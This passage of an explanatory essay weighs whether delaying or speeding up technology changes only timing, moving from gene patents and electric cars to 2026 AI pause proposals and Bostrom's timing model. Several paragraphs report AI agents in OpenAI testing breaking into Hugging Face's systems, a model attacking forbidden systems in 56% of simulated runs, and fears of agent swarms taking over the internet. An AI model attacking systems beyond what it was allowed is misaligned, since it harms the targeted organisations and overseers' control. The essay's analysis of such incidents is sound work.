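She also followed the same genes over time. The number of new papers on a gene rose in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. If researchers had only been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, the number would have jumped and then fallen, but she found no clear sign of this. Fiona Murray and colleagues found something similar for genetically engineered mice. After DuPont's restrictions on the mice ended, citations to papers on them rose by 20 to 40% relative to citations to papers on other mice.

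Williams's cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications don't predict which genes came first. So the second group spent an extra year under protection for reasons that seem to have had little to do with its value. The two groups soon attracted about the same number of new papers each year, but the genes that became public in 2002 stayed ahead in accumulated knowledge, measured by the share with at least a tentative link to some trait.

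To measure the first group's lead, Williams compared the first group in each year with the second group one year later. She could not reject, for any year, the hypothesis that the two were equal. She describes this as consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research. In the terms used for speed-ups, this is a one-year delay, because the second group passes through the same states as the first, a year behind. The loss is permanent in that the second group never makes up the year, but both groups may still end up in the same state. If researchers eventually find all the links, the first group will no longer be ahead.

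The evidence for an exact one-year lag is weaker than the evidence that restrictions reduced research. Williams could follow the genes for only six or seven years after they became public, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there was none. She also compared some genes with others, so if scientists who avoided Celera's genes worked on different ones instead, the 20 to 30% figure overstates the loss to medicine as a whole.

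Celera may also have sped up the whole field. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved the date to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers attributed the faster pace to competition. If they were right, Celera brought much of the genome forward by perhaps two years and held back commercial work on 6% of the genes for up to two years. Williams doesn't estimate the net effect. She says that a different reward for Celera, such as a lump sum, might have given people the earlier sequence without the restrictions.

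### The electric car

Around 1900 Americans could buy steam, electric and petrol cars, and it wasn't obvious that petrol would win. Electric cars were quiet and didn't need cranking by hand. But their owners needed somewhere to charge them, and most of the countryside had no electricity.

The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen (2021) found that most early American car manufacturers might have chosen electric over petrol if the electricity grid had spread a decade or two sooner. They used records of car models to estimate how these choices depended on the surrounding infrastructure, then predicted what manufacturers would have chosen with the earlier grid.

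The statistics can identify an association between electricity supply and the cars that manufacturers chose to make. Using it to infer what would have happened with an earlier grid takes more assumptions than Williams needed. Places with early electricity also tended to have richer customers, better roads and shorter journeys, and it is hard to separate these factors. An earlier grid might have prompted work on better batteries, or drivers might have switched to petrol as soon as they wanted to cross the country. A model fitted to the choices people actually faced provides little evidence about either possibility.

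If the answer is right, the order in which the grid and the car developed had large effects, because bringing the grid alone forward could have led electric cars to win instead of petrol cars. Increasing returns would then have reinforced their lead, as garages, mechanics and filling stations did for petrol cars.

Petrol cars then dominated the market for about a century before electric cars returned. Lithium-ion batteries, which other industries had already developed for portable electronics, helped greatly. A technology that loses an early contest can thus return through progress made elsewhere, although it never makes up for the use it lost in the meantime. Even a long period of dominance, such as petrol's seventy years up to 1970, doesn't show that lock-in is permanent.

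However, the century of petrol cars had effects that the return of the electric car doesn't undo. People built suburbs and motorways for petrol cars, and some people died from the fumes. Some of the carbon dioxide the cars emitted will stay in the air for thousands of years. It is unclear how much of it an earlier switch to electric cars would have prevented, since many of the power stations charging them would have burned coal.

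### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder offer a way to score cases like this in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022). It starts from a state of the world that an action brings about. Significance is how much better or worse the world is, on average, for each year that it is in that state because of the action. Persistence is how long the state lasts. Contingency is the proportion of that time when the world would not have been in the state without the action.

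If the state lasts *T* years with the action and *T*₀ years without it, and the action changes the total value of the future by Δ*V*, the three scores multiply as

Δ*V* / (*T* − *T*₀) × *T* × (*T* − *T*₀) / *T* = Δ*V*.

The terms cancel, so the framework adds no information about the total, but it is useful because it makes people answer the three questions separately. Contingency expresses Ord's test as a fraction. It is zero if the state would have lasted just as long anyway, and one if the state would never have come about otherwise.

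Suppose, with invented dates, that an earlier electricity grid would have made most new cars electric in 1920, that this will otherwise happen in 2035, and that people will use cars until 2300. In the altered history, the state in which most new cars are electric persists for 380 years. Its contingency is 115/380, or about 30%, because it would otherwise have been absent for 115 of those years. Persistence multiplied by contingency is 115 years. If people instead use cars for another ten thousand years, persistence rises to more than 10,000 years and contingency falls to about 1%, but the product is still 115 years.

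A longer future does not make an advancement more valuable, and this is also true of Williams's genes. Knowing that a gene causes a disease may be useful for as long as there is medicine, but learning it a year late means losing only one year of that use.

Uncertainty about the history reduces the score. Suppose there is a 70% chance that drivers would have switched to petrol after ten years even with the earlier grid, and then back to electric on the usual date. The expected difference is 0.3 × 115 + 0.7 × 10, or about 42 years. Significance is also uncertain, because early electric cars with short ranges might have been worse for their owners but better for everyone else.

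The choice of state can also change the answer. If the state is the extra carbon dioxide that petrol cars put into the air, the 2035 switch doesn't end it. Suppose the gas lasts 10,000 years and an earlier grid would have prevented it. If each of those years did a fiftieth as much harm as a year without electric cars, the total harm would equal that of 200 such years, more than the 115 from the cars themselves. But 10,000 years is only 1% of the million-year future in Ord's example, well short of the tenth he suggests for a lasting effect.

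## Whether speeding up or delaying AI changes only the date

If everyone stopped work for a year, including AI developers, safety researchers, lawmakers and chip factories, and nothing else changed in the meantime, the only difference would be that everything afterwards happened a year later. No actual proposal for slowing AI works like this. People who ask for a delay want useful work such as safety research, legislation or public debate to continue while AI development is delayed, and they also have to account for developers who don't slow down.

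### OpenAI's two-week pause

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused some reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

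Engineers also cut research computers off from the internet more strictly and extended their monitoring to more kinds of training. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs. The company restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The pause changed more than the date, because security work continued while training was on hold. OpenAI trained its next models under protections that it probably wouldn't otherwise have had in time. But a trajectory change has to last. If OpenAI would have installed the same protections by the autumn anyway, and nothing irreversible would have happened before then, the histories with and without the pause soon converge. The pause changed the final outcome only if it prevented a permanent disaster, and nobody can observe whether it did. It is best described as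 a small differential delay that may have slightly improved the odds of a good outcome.

OpenAI's tests don't show how much the two weeks in August helped. In simulated versions of the task that led to the break-in, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of research, so those two weeks can't explain much of the difference.

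The pause didn't need to achieve much to be worthwhile for the long run. In Ord's example of a million-year future, delaying the whole world by two weeks reduces total value by about 3.8 units if humanity's end is exogenous. Improving the chance of survival by one part in 21 million would make up for that. One company's pause presumably delays the world by less than two weeks.

The monitoring may slow progress for longer than the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors. As long as the company keeps monitoring, it has less computing power for everything else, so each year it makes a little less progress than it otherwise would.

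### An extra year or two

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, asked for a much longer delay. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment, meaning how reliably AI does what its makers intend.

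Whether a delay changes more than the date depends on whether it also slows alignment research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will reach a critical level in two years and that alignment researchers succeed at a rate of 20% a year. The chance that they succeed in time is 33%. A two-year delay raises it to 55%. But if the delay also halves the pace of alignment research, the chance after four years is still 33%.

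Amodei thinks something like this would have happened if developers had paused in 2023, when many people first called for it. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Safety researchers would have had to wait for better models along with everyone else. He believes today's models give them plenty to work on. He probably exaggerates the contrast, because lawmakers and the public could have used the time in 2023 even if alignment researchers couldn't. He now lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

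Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

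The proposal therefore describes a trajectory change, in which alignment has more time to catch up with capability, but in September it was only a proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other developers supported it, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Without government support, any slowdown depended on what each company was willing to do alone.

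### What the companies did by December

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later said the competitive disadvantage was real, and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* mentions two from Anthropic in November alone.

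On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, for its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if security isn't good enough by then. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay, and that it helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems.

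Smaller research projects continued at Anthropic, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up for some but by no means all of the lost time. Staff reassignments may be the more lasting change. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving over 100 more. That would change the relative pace of safety and capability even if Anthropic never delayed a training run.

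Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a new model that advances the frontier help improve the next generation. Safety research is exempt, so the rule delays only capability work. The wait hardly matters while generations are months apart, but it would matter if AI began to build its own successors very quickly. If each generation needs the help of the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, however fast the AI works. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six. The limit is looser in practice, because older models can keep working on capability during the wait.

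On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety measures improve. If society does relax them, the result is a delay. If it never does, people will permanently go without some capabilities they could have had, which is a trajectory change, whether good or bad.

Independent evaluators could show whether companies use the time as promised. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but says the companies haven't given evaluators everything that employee-like access implies, partly to protect trade secrets. But METR, the non-profit that assesses Anthropic, did report in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without help from AI. At twice the pace, a year of progress takes six months, so a six-week delay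 offsets only about a quarter of the six months saved.

### Decades of research in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what would happen if AI drove a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took ten years, research would run ten times as fast as usual. The protocol that bans blinding laser weapons took 33 months to come into force, and in that time research would advance as much as it otherwise would in more than 27 years. During an American president's four-year term, the world would gain forty years' worth of new technology.

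Amodei makes a similar point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. AI, by contrast, went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Because elections and treaties run on calendar time, this compression would leave people facing each new technology with much more outdated institutions than they would have had by default. The world would therefore pass through different states. If institutions kept up, people would have the same laws and habits at each level of technology as by default, and the compression would be an ordinary rate increase.

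Postponing the explosion doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the first clear warning of some danger comes two years before the danger, and lawmakers need three years from the warning to pass a law. If the whole explosion starts five years later, the warning and the danger both come five years later, and the law is still a year late. If AI progress instead runs at half the pace during the explosion, the danger comes four years after the warning, and the law is a year early. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest when AI is improving fastest, after people can see what they have to deal with.

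AI might also help institutions work faster, for example by drafting laws or checking compliance with treaties. But voters and rival governments would have to trust it first, and some of the dangers might come before that happens.

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI so that society could catch up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company loosely modeled the idea on arms-control agreements for nuclear missiles, and said that the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Whatever Anthropic's motives, its conditions are reasonable, because a slowdown that only some developers join may not give parliaments any extra time.

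### How a delay can backfire

Computing power can accumulate while AI development is paused. Suppose the amount available for the largest training run quadruples every year, and a ban stops such runs but doesn't stop anyone from making chips. If the ban lasted two weeks, developers could start again with about 5% more computing power than before. After six weeks they would have 17% more, and after two years 16 times as much.

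After a pause, developers might jump straight to a level of AI that they would otherwise have reached in several smaller steps. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this among many ways a pause could go wrong, and adds that better algorithms can also accumulate during a pause. People would have no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between, and the time between warning and danger would shrink. The delay would also be shorter than it looked, because developers would quickly recover part of the lost progress.

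This objection hardly matters for OpenAI's two weeks, but it matters much more for a ban of a year or two that ends all at once. It matters less for Amodei's proposal, because he wants developers to keep training models at a slower pace, so people would still see the intermediate ones. A ban could also cover chip production, or limit how quickly developers scale up afterwards, though either would need more enforcement.

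A more immediate problem is that a delay can let a rival finish first. Suppose a careful developer leads a careless one by three months, and whichever finishes first determines the outcome. The careful developer's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the careless developer's carries a 20% risk. If the careful developer pauses for two months of safety work, the risk falls to 8%. If it pauses for four, the careless developer finishes first, and the risk doubles to 20%.

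Real leads seem to be about this short. Bostrom says any lead is a few months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It also says Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over a rival that didn't slow down, a full six-week delay would use up half of it.

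Bostrom finds a pause by the leader alone relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up and needs no new regulator. But it depends on the company's willingness to keep its word. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

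Governments could make a pause last longer, but Bostrom expects that to have more side effects. A national ban with an exemption for defence might move AI into military hands. An international ban could prevent this, but it might need a powerful system of enforcement, and some countries might cheat. It could also become permanent. Research on some important capabilities would then effectively cease, and humanity would never gain them. Though meant to delay AI, such a ban would change the final outcome more than most accelerations could.

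Delay also prolongs other risks. If people face a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from their own technology, and a safe superintelligence would remove it, waiting a year still improves the chance of survival if it reduces the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points. If the risk from AI is about 20%, a reduction of just over 0.08 points is enough, because the background risk matters only in the cases where people would have survived the launch. A reduction that small seems easy to achieve if Amodei is right about what a year or two of alignment research could do. Bostrom warns, however, that the background risk may rise as AI approaches human ability, since more people could make biological weapons and governments might have more reason to go to war.

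### The interests of people alive today

A year's delay may change only when civilization benefits from AI, yet still determine whether a particular person lives to benefit. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved them, and a delay postpones it for everyone, then a two-week delay would result in more than two million deaths that could have been prevented.

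In 2003 Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed to anyone who gives future people full weight, but he accepted that people already alive might want more speed. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much more. It considers only the interests of existing people and sets aside exotic possibilities such as our living in a simulation. In a note above the forum version, he says he had also planned to analyse what would minimise existential risk, but left that for later and might never do it.

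He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. A successful superintelligence ends ageing and gives everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. A failure kills everybody at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching it immediately gives people a longer life on average than never launching it whenever

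(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking by this standard. The long lives do most of the work. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The real choice includes waiting until superintelligence is safer. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. Waiting pays as long as the year's improvement in safety is worth more than the lives that end in the meantime. If *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

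*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. With *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the formula gives these waits.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
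| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety improves slowly, but if it improves very slowly, people have little reason to wait. Very fast improvement soon makes further waiting unnecessary. A launch after a short wait isn't necessarily safe. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when it reaches about 19%, because by then people would lose more from another year of deaths than they would gain from another year of safety research.

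Bostrom then argues that caring less about later years usually favours a longer wait, but that it favours a shorter one if life after superintelligence would be much better. He also argues that people who dislike gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer. Old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours speed. If medicine were about to reduce deaths from ageing by 90% without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait for decades.

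He concludes that in many cases it is best to develop a system capable of superintelligence quickly, perhaps sooner than developers would by default, and then to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In his model, safety research speeds up once such a system exists, because researchers can examine it and use it to help them. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. Tests during the pause can show whether to wait longer.

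On this view, OpenAI's August pause and Amodei's extra year or two may come too early to bring the greatest benefit. But Amodei claims that current models are already a rich source of evidence, which suggests that slowing down early could help more than this view implies. The compression argument also favours starting early, because if AI development is fastest when a long pause would help most, a developer may have to practise slowing down before then. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

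Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. This reaction to the 97% figure is understandable, but the figure is only the point at which a gamble stops lengthening life on average. That doesn't mean anyone should accept such a gamble. As Bostrom himself notes, few people would accept even a coin toss between death and doubling their remaining years. Another objection is that living people also want their children to do well and the world to go on, which a count of their own years leaves out.

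Others would go further than Bostrom and usually put people alive today, or about to be born, ahead of speculative effects millions of years from now. This view removes most of the case for very long delays but still supports safety, because a catastrophe that killed everybody would kill all the people it is meant to protect.

### Facts and values

The best time to launch advanced AI can depend heavily on whose interests count. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching against the background risk of waiting. If only humanity's long-run survival matters, it is best to wait until the proportional increase in the chance of success from another year's delay no longer exceeds the yearly background risk. For a 20% risk from AI that falls by 10% a year, the table gives a wait of 8 months. If there is also a background risk of 0.1% a year that superintelligence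 would remove, someone who cares only about long-run survival should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%.

Both calculations use the same facts, so the gap between 8 months and 29 years comes entirely from values. If the goal is to keep existing people alive, the risk of waiting is their 2.5% yearly chance of dying, whereas if the goal is humanity's survival, the risk is a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, because later generations replace those who die.

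Risk estimates can matter as much as values. If the background risk is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the 29-year wait shrinks to about 8 years. Someone who cares only about long-run survival but puts the risk of launching today at 1% should wait only about 7 months. Someone who cares only about existing people but puts that risk at 80% should wait 14 years. The person focused on long-run survival would therefore advise the shorter delay, the reverse of what one might expect from their values.

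It is often unclear which kind of disagreement is behind a dispute. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: the danger from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his disagreement with people who want a pause is mainly about whether China and others would take part. If he wouldn't, it must be about how dangerous AI is, or how much its benefits to people alive now should count.

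Differences in values can also undo improvements in safety. Binder warns that selfish actors who want to survive have reason to accept larger risks than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. On Bostrom's simplest figures, an actor who cared only about living longer would refuse to launch a system with a 98% chance of killing everyone. If a newly published technique reduced that chance to 90%, the same actor would launch the system.
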